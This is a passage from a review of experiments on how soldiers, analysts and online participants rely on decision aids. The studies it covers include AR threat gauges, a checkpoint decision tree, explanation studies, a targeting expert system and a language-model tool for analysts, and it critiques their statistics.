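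False icons hurt performance more than missing ones, and errors did more harm when the targets were far away. Trust and workload ratings changed less than performance did, so people may not notice how much a bad aid harms their performance. The comparison between the two kinds of error is not entirely clean, because the two groups were doing rather different searches. At 25% reliability, one group had 36 tanks to find, 9 of them marked, while the other had only 9 tanks, along with 27 marked houses.

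### A threat gauge above the target

The next Army experiment gave soldiers advice on whether a target was friend or foe. Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024), in *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, kept the entry point and the blended camouflage but added a gauge above the box. The gauge showed a simulated threat estimate from 0 (certainly friendly) to 100 (certainly an enemy), either as a bar that filled up or as a row of ten dots.

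The gauge updated ten times a second and became steadier and more accurate as the figure approached, so a soldier could judge the aid's uncertainty from how much the gauge jumped around. The aid thus combined advice with a form of stated confidence, but it gave no reasons, such as which part of the uniform the software had recognised.

The researchers also put the soldiers under more time pressure by awarding points and adding a small chance that a trial would end early, with an enemy opening fire or a friend disappearing. Average decision time fell from 15.7 seconds in the first experiment to 3.3 seconds, and the error rate on unmixed camouflage rose from 7% to about 27%. Haste is the most likely cause of the extra errors, although other details of the task had also changed.

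Thirty-six soldiers took part, and the analysis covers 29 of them. The researchers predicted that the gauges would improve accuracy and that the dots would work best, but they found little evidence that overall error rates differed between the box alone, the bar and the dots.

The gauges may have changed which errors the soldiers made. With the box alone, they were cautious about calling a figure in unmixed camouflage an enemy. When such a figure started far away, an estimated 18% of their "enemy" judgements were wrong, compared with 38% of their "friend" judgements. With the dots, the rates were 33% and 37%, so the extra caution had almost disappeared. The table lists a 39% error rate for "enemy" judgements with the bar, but the interval printed beside it is 1% to 22%, so at least one of those numbers must be wrong.

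Gardony and colleagues conclude that soldiers trusted the gauge more when the target was hard to see. That would be reasonable with a good aid, but this one was least accurate when the figure was far away, and a soldier who decided within 3.3 seconds would have seen mostly its early, unsteady estimates. The result could therefore be an early sign of overreliance that leads soldiers to shoot friends. The evidence is weak, because the plausible ranges are wide: 6% to 34% for the 18% figure and 20% to 47% for the 33% figure. A programming error also added a variable delay of about a second to the recorded times for distant targets, so the researchers could not analyse whether the gauges made soldiers faster.

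### A rule for the checkpoint

With a readable model, people can work out the answer themselves instead of interpreting a gauge. In *Risk Assessment in Peacekeeping*, Keller, Czienskowski and colleagues (2026) tested three such models as aids for deciding whether a vehicle approaching a peacekeeping checkpoint carries civilians or a suicide bomber.

Soldiers have found it very difficult to tell attackers from civilians at checkpoints. Keller and Katsikopoulos earlier analyzed more than 1,000 reports from checkpoints in Afghanistan and found 204 civilians injured or killed, and no case in which soldiers had averted a suicide attack by vehicle. They then used interviews with military personnel to derive a rule that produced 60% fewer false alarms than unaided soldiers had. The reports are much weaker evidence on how many attackers the rule would stop, because they contain no averted attacks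 to compare it with.

The rule is a fast-and-frugal tree, a short series of questions in which every answer either settles the matter or leads to the next question:

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Is there more than one person in the vehicle? | Let it pass | Go to question 2 |
| 2. Is it slowing down or stopping? | Go to question 3 | Treat it as hostile |
| 3. Is there any other sign of a threat, such as an intelligence warning? | Treat it as hostile | Let it pass |

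A car with a driver and two passengers passes at the first question, whatever else it does. A lone driver who fails to slow down counts as hostile at the second. If the lone driver slows down, the answer depends on whether there is any other warning. If all eight combinations of these three yes-or-no facts are equally common, the tree needs 1.75 questions on average.

The other two models gave the same answer as the first in all eight cases, so any difference between the groups had to come from the format. The complete tree always took users through all three questions, which gave it eight separate endings. The risk table listed the eight combinations with a level of risk for each, and users had to shoot if the risk was above 50%. Western militaries use such tables to give troops information about threats.

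The researchers assigned 62 people to each model. The participants, whose average age was 26, came from the subject pool of a Max Planck Institute in Berlin, and only eight of the 186 had any military service. They studied their model for three minutes and then watched video clips of vehicles approaching a checkpoint. A vehicle took about 17 seconds to arrive, or 27 if it slowed down. After each decision, the participants saw the outcome and then skippable feedback, lasting up to 15 seconds, on whether they had applied the model correctly.

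Participants continued until they had classified each of the eight combinations correctly five times in a row, which took at least 40 trials. About 12 to 15 minutes later, they had to reproduce the model from memory in a surprise test.

| Measure | Fast-and-frugal tree | Complete tree | Risk table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials needed to learn the model (median) | 47 | 52.5 | 50.5 |
| Total time spent on feedback (median) | 136 s | 198 s | 227 s |
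| Mistakes in applying the model (mean) | 10.1% | 12.6% | 13.1% |
| Score on the memory test (mean) | 98% | 91% | 82% |
| People with a perfect memory score | 94% | 79% | 48% |

The fast-and-frugal tree did best on every measure. The error rates in the table come from the paper's detailed statistics. The rates in its text (9%, 14% and 15%) rank the models in the same order but make the gap look about twice as large. The abstract also describes all the effects as large, but the labels in the test results range from small to medium-large.

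The fast-and-frugal tree had its clearest advantage in recall, at least over the risk table. More than half of the people who had used the table dozens of times could not reproduce it correctly 15 minutes later. People with weaker numeracy had particular trouble recalling the table and the complete tree, but not the fast-and-frugal tree. This is probably the most useful result for an army, because soldiers at a checkpoint may have to work from memory long after their training.

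The evidence for faster learning is weaker. Users of the fast-and-frugal tree needed a median of 7 trials beyond the minimum, compared with 12.5 and 10.5 in the other two groups. These figures cover only 153 people, apparently because they exclude those who never learned to skip the feedback, though skipping it should not affect the number of trials. Learning speed and correct use are also not separate results, because the researchers counted mistakes during the learning trials, and each mistake reset a counter and so prolonged the learning.

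Keller and colleagues estimate that switching to the fast-and-frugal tree could save several hundred hours in training 5,000 soldiers. By their own averages, the total would be only roughly 90 to 140 hours, since feedback time was 65 seconds shorter per person than with the complete tree and 101 seconds shorter than with the table. A saving this small per soldier is not much of a reason to change the training, though better recall is a stronger one.

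The experiment does not show whether the fast-and-frugal tree speeds up decisions. The approaching vehicle set the time limit, and the researchers report how long people looked at feedback but not how long they took to classify each vehicle. The tree may also save less time than one would expect from its short path, because its first question is how many people are in the vehicle, and participants could usually see this only when the vehicle was close. A soldier who follows the questions in order would often have to wait for the first answer even though the second was already visible.

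All three models can be reduced to one rule, which is to shoot if the driver is alone and there is at least one other sign of hostility. In the debriefing, eight users of the complete tree and nine users of the risk table said they had worked out this rule and used it, but only one user of the fast-and-frugal tree said so. Some people given a complicated model apparently build a simple one for themselves. By providing the simple model, the designer can spare them that work and make sure the model is correct.

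### Explaining an aid or teaching a rule

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued that high-stakes decisions should use models people can read, rather than explanations added to unreadable ones. The checkpoint experiment is some of the best evidence that people can learn and apply a readable model under time pressure. It tests only part of her argument, because all three groups had readable models and none received a verdict from complex software with an explanation attached. The experiment also had no group that worked without help.

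The two approaches differ most in when soldiers do the reading. The explanation of a complex aid comes with the advice, so soldiers have to read it while the vehicle is approaching. If they use a rule instead, they read it earlier, in training. The New York City Fire Department used a rule of this kind to sort casualties on the morning of 11 September 2001. Responders first checked whether a person could walk, and classed anyone who could as not needing urgent help.

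A rule also lets other people check the reasoning in advance. A commander or military lawyer can look at the checkpoint tree and object that it lets through a car carrying two people even if the car is speeding towards the barrier and intelligence has warned about it. Someone reading explanations one vehicle at a time could find that flaw only if such a car appeared.

But the person at the checkpoint may be no better at noticing the flaw in the moment. Keller and colleagues trained participants to apply their model exactly and counted every departure from it as a mistake. The experiment was therefore not designed to detect overreliance, which can occur with rules as well as software. Participants also had almost no military knowledge that might have led them to object. Soldiers may behave differently, and researchers have begun to compare military and civilian participants in survey-style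 experiments, including one with 236 West Point cadets and 702 members of the public (Defense One, 2026).

Some identification tasks cannot be reduced to a rule. The checkpoint tree works because a person can see or be told each of its three facts, but no short list of questions will tell someone whether a smear of bright dots in a radar image is a tank, or which side a half-blended camouflage pattern belongs to. In those tasks, software may recognise something that people cannot, and people need some way to judge its answer. The Toronto results suggest that when people have only a few seconds, the most practical help is an indication of reliability built into the advice.

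Bryant reports that some participants in the Canadian experiments weighed all the evidence while others used shortcuts, depending on both the person and the situation. A single rule may therefore suit some soldiers better than others, although the Berlin participants learned theirs without much difficulty.

An attacker who learns that cars with passengers get through can bring a passenger, and Bryant notes that opponents in this kind of conflict change their tactics quickly. The army would then have to teach soldiers a new decision tree. That would take only fifty practice trials, but soldiers who remember the old tree almost perfectly might keep using it under pressure. The checkpoint experiment did not test how well people replace one rule with another.

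## Online experiments with large samples

Researchers who want several hundred participants usually recruit them through websites such as Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do short tasks for pay, or send a survey to cadets or serving soldiers. Recruiting this way is cheap. For example, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020) paid 300 people $4 each, or $1,200 in total, for *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*

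With 50 people in each of two groups, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a little over half a standard deviation. With 1,000 in each, it has the same chance of detecting a difference of an eighth of a standard deviation. Large samples also let researchers show each person only one version of a display, whereas an experimenter with a dozen pilots needs to test every pilot in every condition. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) found a problem with testing the same people in more than one condition. In their first experiment, 159 people solved puzzles in four blocks, with a timer on the screen in every other block. People who had worked against the timer kept up the pace after it disappeared, so the later blocks without a timer no longer measured unhurried work. For a second experiment,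 the researchers recruited 403 people, of whom 316 passed the practice questions and later checks, and gave each person either a timer throughout or none at all.

Participants in large online experiments have less training and less at stake, and researchers have less control over their equipment. Of the 207 people who started the first puzzle experiment, 44 failed the practice questions, and the main incentive for those who passed was a $3 bonus for the best performer in each group. In another online experiment, the size of the images depended on each participant's screen, which would be a serious problem in a study of radar imagery. Some large studies are surveys, in which people say what they would do. The Australian Army Research Centre has published work that instead put participants in realistic simulations and recorded their choices.

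Several of the large experiments that are relevant to military AI tested only how people respond to advice given without an explanation, so they are useful mainly as a baseline.

### The same advice with and without reasons

Alufaisan and colleagues compared participants who had no aid, participants who saw the prediction of a working machine-learning model, and participants who saw the prediction with an explanation. Many of the military experiments lack this comparison. Two of the five authors worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, but the task was civilian. Participants read a short description of a real person and predicted either whether a criminal defendant would reoffend within two years or whether someone had a high income. They had no time limit and learned the right answer after each of the 50 cases.

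On the income cases, the model was right about 84% of the time, and people did better with its predictions than without them. Adding explanations made no reliable difference (p = 0.28). On the reoffending cases, the model was right 69% of the time, but its predictions, with or without explanations, did not reliably help people, who scored about 64% on their own. Participants followed the model more often when it was right than when it was wrong, but explanations did not increase this difference. Explanations also did not noticeably slow people down or make them more confident.

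In the income cases, people given both a prediction and an explanation did much better than people with no aid (p < 0.001). Alufaisan and colleagues point out that this would have looked like a clear success for explanation without the group that saw predictions alone. They also say that a lack of statistical power does not explain their result, but this is true only for fairly large effects. Participants' scores had a standard deviation of around ten percentage points, so even with both kinds of case combined, the experiment could easily have missed a gain of two or three points.

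The explanation may not have helped because of its type. It was an "anchor", a rule that names a few facts that are enough to determine the model's prediction, whatever the other facts are. In an invented example, the model predicts reoffending for anyone under 25 with more than three earlier offences. That rule describes the model equally well when the prediction is wrong, and the person's age and record were already on the screen. RoboLeader's short reasons, by contrast, could help a supervisor spot a mistake because they named a hazard that the supervisor might know had cleared.

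Participants' accounts of their own behaviour were unreliable. Of the 100 people who saw explanations, 34 said they had used the model's predictions, compared with 21 of the 100 who saw predictions alone, but the group with explanations did not follow the predictions reliably more often. Most participants would have done better by always agreeing with the model. Only 14 of the 200 people with an aid scored higher than the model, and 10 of those 14 had seen no explanation.

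If an aid's reasons add so little, people may need more facts about the situation. *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (Srivastava and Feigh, 2024) compared these two kinds of help using data from 180 people recruited online. One group saw only the aid's recommendation. A second also saw context, the information about the situation that the aid had used. A third saw the recommendation and a one-sentence explanation citing two or three figures in its favour, and a fourth saw the recommendation with both context and explanation. When the aid was wrong, the figures in the explanation were ambiguous or contradicted the recommendation, so a careful reader might have noticed the error.

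People given context agreed with the aid's recommendations about as often as people given explanations, but those given context were less inclined to overrely on the aid and better at identifying the conditions in which it went wrong. Both kinds of help made people more confident in their own decisions, and both increased mental demand by about the same amount.

This agrees with the cockpit and combat-centre experiments, where people benefited most from displays that supplied a fact they needed. The support is weaker than it appears, because only the two groups that saw explanations were new. The context group and the group with neither kind of help came from the researchers' earlier experiments. Participants were therefore not randomly assigned between the context and explanation groups, and a difference in who signed up at the time could have produced some of the result. Randomly assigning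 participants to all four groups in one experiment would fix this at little cost.

### Six displays in a missile-defence game

In *Comparing Levels and Types of Situational-Awareness based Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2022), Daronnat, Azzopardi and Halvey had 180 online participants defend cities under time pressure by shooting down missiles. Three missiles appeared every four or five seconds, some hidden by moving clouds. Of all the missiles, 30% were not heading for a city and could be ignored. In some sessions, an aiming agent moved the crosshair for the player, who could take over at any time. The agent made the wrong choice 20% of the time, either aiming at a harmless missile or ignoring a dangerous one.

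Everyone played four sessions: first without help, and then, in varying order, with the aiming agent, with a visual explanation, and with both. Each session had a two-minute easy level and a two-minute hard level. The study tested six kinds of explanation, with 30 people for each. The table gives results for the sessions with an explanation but no aiming agent. The first two columns of figures show the change, in percentage points, from the same people's session without help.

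| What the display showed | Dangerous missiles hit | Share of hits that were on dangerous missiles | Trust (1 to 7) | Workload (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red triangles on threats, green shapes on others | −1 | −1 | 3.25 | 55 |
| Numbers giving the order of priority | +4 | +5 | 3.72 | 56 |
| Red squares, larger for higher priority | +7 | +1 | 4.27 | 58 |
| The path of each missile | +3 | +5 | 4.75 | 58 |
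| The agent's planned route between targets | −9 | −1 | 4.05 | 58 |
| A graph of the team's performance | 0 | +2 | 4.30 | 54 |

Only the planned route clearly did harm. People shown this display hit a smaller share of the dangerous missiles than before, despite having had more practice. A line showing where an agent would aim next presumably distracts someone who is doing the aiming. The display of missile paths let players see which missiles would hit a city, and these players wasted fewer shots on harmless ones. The coloured squares helped people hit more of the dangerous missiles but did little to stop them hitting harmless ones.

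Three of these displays are closer to advice than to explanation. The triangles, numbers and squares showed players which missiles to shoot at but not why, much as the boxes in the soldiers' headsets marked figures without identifying them. Daronnat and colleagues classify the numbers as "descriptive", because they inform the player's own decision, and the squares as "prescriptive", because they guide the player towards a particular choice. Since both displays ranked targets, this distinction is hard to defend, as is the conclusion that descriptive explanations work better.

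The six groups also differed in skill at the game before they got any help. Subtracting the gains from the final scores shows that 93% of the triangle group's unaided hits were on dangerous missiles, compared with 82% to 85% in the other groups. The triangle group had little room to improve, which may be why its display appeared useless. The gap between it and the other groups is much larger than the published margins of error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Daronnat and colleagues recruited people for particular groups and do not mention assigning them at random.

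Players scored higher whenever they had the aiming agent, with or without an explanation. Comparing sessions with the agent alone to sessions with the agent and an explanation would best test the effect of explanation, but the statistical tests instead compare the six explanations with one another. When players had both the agent and an explanation, those who saw the planned route took control from the agent less than those who saw the triangles, the squares or the missile paths. They also trusted the agent more than the triangle group did. The paper's discussion reverses this trust result and then concludes that trust and reliance did not match, although both were higher with the planned route.

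Workload did not differ reliably among the six displays, although the paper's conclusion mentions an increase with descriptive displays. The aiming agent reduced workload in every group. Having the agent do part of the job apparently saved players more effort than any explanation did.

### Soldiers judging a proposed strike

The largest military sample in this area comes from *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July. According to the abstract, reproduced in Bruce Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the researchers built a replica of a real targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The University of Haifa's project page, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, describes a planned experimental survey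 in which people would assess intelligence on a target from either AI or human analysts.

According to Shereshevsky's summary in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The researchers found no sign of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine, and called the pattern algorithmic aversion. The gap between human and machine disappeared when participants received more detailed information. A reader's comment under Schneier's post describes this detail as three points of source data for each proposed strike, shown only in the second experiment.

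If that description is right, the evidence that explanations have an effect comes from comparing two separate experiments. Randomly giving only some participants the source data would have provided stronger evidence, because the two experiments may also have differed in their participants or scenarios. Still, the sample is large and the participants were soldiers, so the finding deserves more attention than most survey results about military AI.

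Closing the gap may not be an improvement. Willingness to approve strikes corresponds to response bias, not to sensitivity. If source data make soldiers as willing to accept a machine's proposal as a human's, that is good only if the machine is as reliable as the human. To find out whether the data improved judgement, researchers would have to include proposals with flaws that the data could reveal, such as a phone that had changed hands, and count how many of these proposals participants rejected.

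### Following advice that gives no reasons

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants deferred to a machine far more than the Israeli soldiers did. The researchers ran one experiment with 135 students in a laboratory and another with 423 people online. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial pictures for about two-thirds of a second each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One picture then returned without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant could change the answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot introduced itself as fallible, and its opinions were random.

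| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Identifications right at first | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Identifications right after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Identifications reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Decisions to fire or withdraw reversed when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

Random disagreement thus reduced accuracy by roughly 20 percentage points. The robot disagreed in only half of the rounds, and people almost never changed their minds when it agreed, so the loss over the whole task was about half as large. The online figure of 41.3% seems slightly too low. Participants reversed 67.3% of their answers when the robot disagreed, and they were more willing to give up wrong answers than right ones. At least 45% of their final answers in those rounds should therefore have been correct, unless they happened to start out unusually accurate.

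The robot's appearance made little difference, as people reversed 65% of their identifications when a plain machine disagreed in a text box and 68% when a talkative humanoid did. The robot's perceived intelligence and people's own uncertainty mattered more. Those who changed their answers had been about 50% confident in them, compared with about 66% for those who kept theirs.

Participants had little reason to distrust the robot, because they never learned whether it was right and could no longer see the evidence when it gave its assessment. An explanation could not have referred them to anything still on the screen. The experiment is a good baseline for decisions in which the operator can no longer check anything, but people would probably defer less often if they could still look at the image. Participants could take as long as they liked to decide, so time pressure affected only what they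 saw.

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), participants could check the advice they received, at least in the easier rounds. Defense One reported on this experiment, which included West Point cadets and members of the public. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was their own side's or an enemy's from the taper of its wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. They then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The only background on the adviser was whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still undergoing it. This was a vague disclosure of reliability and didn't explain any particular recommendation.

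Horowitz and Kahn ran the same experiment in 2022 with 9,000 adults in nine countries. They found that reliance on AI followed a curve resembling the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge are the most overconfident. Only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly, so the curve depends more on people's familiarity and experience with AI than on their knowledge of it. In 2025, Kahn and colleagues surveyed 236 cadets and compared them with the 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had been to university.

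| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Right in untimed practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Changed answer after advice | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| After advice from a well-tested adviser | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| After advice from an adviser still being tested | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice in easier rounds (adjusted) | 8% | 18% |

The paper's summary tables list higher overall switching rates, 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, without explaining why they are higher. In both sets of figures, cadets switched a little over half as often as the public. Because the researchers decided at random whether the advice was right, it should have contradicted about half of all first answers. The public therefore switched between a quarter and a half of the time when the advice contradicted them, compared with about two-thirds in the robot experiment.

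Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets had better-calibrated trust in the AI than the public did, perhaps because of their training. A simpler explanation may be that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft. The public scored barely above chance in the practice rounds, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by switching to the AI's answer. The difference in overreliance remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill. Participants' knowledge of AI and experience with it did not predict whether they followed wrong advice, which counts against the idea that the cadets' AI education protected them from overreliance.

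The cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answers when the adviser was labelled as well tested, while the public ignored the label. The cadets' response is sensible if such labels are accurate. In this experiment, however, the adviser labelled as well tested was right no more often than the other adviser, so paying attention to the label could not have improved anyone's accuracy. An army that wants its officers to respond to test results therefore has to make sure the results apply to the conditions in which they will use the aid.

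Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, and take this as a sign that aversion to algorithms is more common than overreliance. But the 45% is not evidence of aversion, because it seems to include people who agreed with the advice all along. The researchers counted advice as followed only if someone switched to it, so a person who was right from the start and stayed right would count as rejecting it. Their analysis covers 1,592 rounds for the public, about the number of easier rounds in which the public received any AI advice (702 people, five rounds each, AI advice in four-ninths of them, or 1,560). If they had included only rounds in which the AI contradicted the first answer, the number would have been about half that.

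### Working against a timer

Swaroop and colleagues' puzzles are the most relevant to the worry that a hurried operator will accept advice without checking it. Participants prescribed medicines to imaginary sick aliens by matching symptoms to a list of rules. The aid recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a correct but inferior one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time. The aid explained its recommendation by naming an intermediate symptom that led to it, which participants could check against the rules. Participants under time pressure saw one clock for the whole session and another that counted down 60 seconds for each alien. When the second clock reached zero, its numbers turned red, but nothing else happened.

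The experiments always showed advice and explanation together, so they cannot separate the effects of the two. They varied when people saw this help. Some people saw it along with the puzzle, while others had to answer first, then saw the help and could revise their answer. Another group got a random mix of these two formats and no help.

In the second experiment, in which people either always or never had a timer, time pressure increased overreliance among those who saw the help immediately (p = 0.008). Under pressure, they were faster and followed more bad recommendations than people who had to answer before seeing the help. Their overall accuracy was about the same, because quickly accepting good advice made up for accepting bad advice. Without a timer, the timing of the help made no reliable difference to accuracy, speed or overreliance.

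In the first experiment, people under time pressure who saw the help immediately took 39 seconds per puzzle and followed 56% of the wrong or inferior recommendations. Those who answered before seeing it took 56 seconds and followed 42%, although this difference in overreliance was not statistically reliable. The extra 17 seconds may be acceptable for an analyst working through a set of images, but by then a vehicle would already have reached a soldier at a checkpoint.

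Time pressure does not always have this effect. Swaroop and colleagues cite work by Cao and others in which time pressure sometimes increased and sometimes decreased reliance on advice people received after giving their own answers, depending on the task and when the pressure began. They also cite Rastogi and others, who found that giving people more time made them less likely to stick to an AI's suggestion and more likely to use their own knowledge.

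When there was no timer, people in the mixed group overrelied on immediate help more than people who got it with every puzzle. Other researchers have seen this before and call it a scarcity effect. It disappeared under time pressure, possibly because hurried people were already relying on the help so heavily. The effect could matter for military aids that work intermittently, for instance because a sensor or data link drops out, since operators may be less critical of advice they have just had to do without.

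Each person's tendency to overrely was fairly stable. Whether someone was in the more or less overreliant half of the sample during the first ten minutes predicted their half during the last ten, with or without a timer. Swaroop and colleagues also report that overreliers worked faster. They give a correlation of −0.04 among 138 people under time pressure, which is far too weak to be significant, so the number is probably another statistic, such as a regression slope.

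They suggest adapting the help to the person, for example by making overreliers answer before they see the aid's advice. In the mixed group, people who overrelied less scored higher than both the aid alone and people with no aid, while the overreliers did not. This comparison is partly circular, since people who reject more wrong advice will usually score higher. A fairer test would identify overreliers in one session and, in a second, randomly assign half of them to answer first.

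## Prototype walkthroughs and interviews with practitioners

People can follow an aid's advice without understanding the reasoning behind it, and accuracy scores from a large experiment would not show this. Some researchers have instead shown practitioners a prototype or mock-up and asked what they thought of it. Tolcott, Lehner and Mullin (1989), in *User-Interaction with Self-Learning Systems*, did this with US Air Force targeteers, who recommend what to bomb and in what order. The targeteers received a ranked list of targets from an expert system and had to work out why it had ranked the targets in that order.

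### A storyboard of a targeting system

The expert system was a simulated aid in the form of a notebook with tabbed pages. In the scenario, the enemy had 16 air bases, and the commander wanted air superiority within three days. For each day, the notebook listed the bases to attack and the parts of each base to hit, such as maintenance facilities or unsheltered aircraft. The system valued each strike by a ratio of benefit to cost:

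value of a strike = enemy sorties prevented per day ÷ friendly sorties required

A sortie is one flight by one aircraft. In an invented example, a base can launch 60 sorties a day, and a strike on its maintenance facility would cut that by 20%, or 12 sorties. If the strike takes eight friendly sorties, its value is the ratio of 12 to 8, or 1.5. The system chose the highest-value strikes across all bases until the plan used more than 300 F-16 sorties. It then ranked the bases by the total ratio for the strikes planned at each.

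Eight targeteers at Shaw Air Force Base, who averaged about five years in the job, took part. All of them heard a briefing on the system and could look up the expert judgements behind its calculations. Four also received a one-page summary of the steps in the calculation. The researchers also varied the displays, giving half the targeteers maps and a data sheet for each base, which were meant to match how targeteers think. The others had the same information in large tables covering every base at once, which was closer to how the system worked.

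The targeteers did two things for the top three targets on each day. They picked from a list the factors that had made the target valuable, and they ranked the parts of the base by how much each contributed. To score the rankings, the researchers split them into pairs and counted how many pairs were in the right order. With two people in each combination of summary and display, it is possible to show everyone's scores:

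| Materials | Factors right (of 43) | Pairs in the right order (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| Summary, with maps | 28 and 19 | 43 and 29 |
| Summary, with tables | 27 and 37 | 26 and 32 |
| No summary, with maps | 21 and 25 | 20 and 35 |
| No summary, with tables | 33 and 17 | 31 and 21 |

Targeteers with the summary got 65% of the factors right, compared with 56% for those without it. They also put 59% of the pairs in the right order, compared with 49%. Random ranking would order half the pairs correctly, so the targeteers without the summary seem to have learned almost nothing about the system's priorities from a briefing and a notebook of data.

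The benefit of the summary is plausible but far from established. Two people with identical materials could differ by 16 factors, while the two groups differed by fewer than four on average. Randomly splitting the eight scores into two groups of four would give the first group a lead at least as large as the summary group's about one time in four on the factors and one time in six on the pairs. Tolcott and colleagues call their results "only suggestive" in the discussion, but state without qualification in the abstract that people with the summary performed better.

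The style of display had no consistent effect. People with tables identified more factors (114 in total, against 93 with maps), but people with maps ordered more pairs correctly (127 against 110). The researchers conclude that understanding the system matters more than displays that suit the user's view of the problem. This conclusion depends on the summary having helped on both tasks, because the largest gap in the factor scores was between the two displays.

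The displays may have affected how often targeteers opened the pages of expert judgements. All four with tables opened them more than 30 times. Of the four with maps, one opened them 43 times and the others twice, once and never. Looking at these pages did not obviously help. The two people who consulted them most had the two lowest factor scores, and the person who did best at ordering pairs had opened them only twice. Targeteers hardly used the maps themselves, even though they rely heavily on maps in their normal work.

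### Solving the problem first

The researchers learned more from the targeteers' comments than from their scores. Participants typically worked out their own target list, compared it with the system's, and asked why the system had selected one base over the one they would have chosen. The notebook made this question hard to answer because targeteers had to find the figures for both bases and work out which ones accounted for the difference.

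Many of the disagreements were about the system's goal. Some targeteers objected to ranking targets by the number of enemy sorties prevented, and one thought friendly forces should do as much damage as possible. Others would have hit command centres immediately, because losing them would paralyse a hierarchical enemy. The step-by-step summary could not settle these disagreements because it explained how the calculation worked but not why it was appropriate. Tolcott and colleagues recommend also giving users the reasoning behind the experts' numbers, and letting them compare their own choice with the system's at several levels of detail, from the overall ratio down to the equation.

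At least one disagreement came from a flaw in the system. After scoring the answers, the researchers noticed that the system gave high value to attacking unsheltered aircraft even at bases that had only one or two, which they considered contrary to any reasonable answer. Targeteers with sensible priorities therefore lost marks. Without the affected pairs, the scores rise to 64% with the summary and 55% without it, so the targeteers who lacked the summary did slightly better than chance after all. The flaw could have tested overreliance if the targeteers had been asked to approve or reject the plan, but they only had to explain it.

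Tolcott and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Lehner and Zirk that suggests disagreement between a person and an expert system can be useful. Each had only part of the data, and they had to solve a problem together. People who had learned how the system reasoned did better, and among them, the best results came when their own method differed from the system's. Two methods can catch different mistakes if the person understands why the answers differ.

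The targeteer study was originally meant to test whether people notice when a learning system's values change. The researchers planned to alter the values between problems, but a pilot with four other targeteers showed that even one problem was hard enough. The final version kept only a smaller change, in which the value of hitting each part of a base depended on whether the commander wanted the effect in one, two or three days. The participants apparently overlooked this, misread the table or disagreed with it, even though the researchers had explained the table to them. Tolcott and colleagues suggest alerting users to each change and highlighting the new values until users have seen them. That advice is still relevant to any aid whose developers update the model while people are using it.

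### Analysts with a language model

Many intelligence analysts work mainly with text, which language models can now search and summarise for them. For *VisPile*, Coscia and Endert (2025) spent a year designing such a tool with members of the US intelligence community, then asked six professional analysts to try it for an hour each while thinking aloud. The analysts explored 845 invented news reports about a kidnapping on a fictional island. They could drag reports into piles and ask a language model to summarise a pile, list the people in it or answer questions about it.

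The model was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which newer models have long since surpassed, so the number of mistakes it made is only of historical interest. The ways those mistakes confused the analysts are more likely to remain relevant. The model invented a name for an acronym, gave one analyst inconsistent answers, and failed to report a fact that was in the documents. The analyst who encountered that omission could not tell whether the documents lacked the fact or the model had missed it.

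Every analyst was concerned about trusting and understanding the tool, but they dealt with this differently. One started with no trust and read more of the documents. Another thought the model would be better than a person at finding things in a large collection, and planned to start from its answer and check the details later. They mostly wanted explanations of where a statement had come from, rather than how the model worked.

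The tool's Link button matched sentences in the model's answer to the most similar sentences in the documents. Three of the six analysts used it to check facts. The linked sentences are a convenient place to start checking, but they may not support the answer. If a report says that a police officer bribed a businessman and the model reverses the two, the sentences will still be very similar, and an analyst has to read the linked sentence to notice the error. Linking also doesn't help analysts find facts that the answer leaves out. For that, the tool had a Suggest button, which brought in more documents related to the answer. One analyst used it to find something in the collection that the model had not reported.

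Analysts could also compare the model's answers with a list of short facts, each linked to its source documents. Coscia and Endert call these facts "ground-truth" data, but GPT-3.5 Turbo had extracted them from the same documents. If it misread a report the same way both times, the answer and the fact would agree but both be wrong. Checking the source documents is therefore a better safeguard than comparing the answers with the facts.

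The targeteers asked for an explanation when the system's answer conflicted with their own. By contrast, the language-model tool attracted these analysts largely because it spared them the reading they would have needed to form an answer, and one said, "I want to use those features". Analysts who have not formed an answer have nothing to compare with the tool's, and so no reason to suspect a plausible mistake. Making people answer before they see the aid's advice, as in the puzzle experiments, would restore the comparison but take away much of the time saved.

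### What analysts say they need

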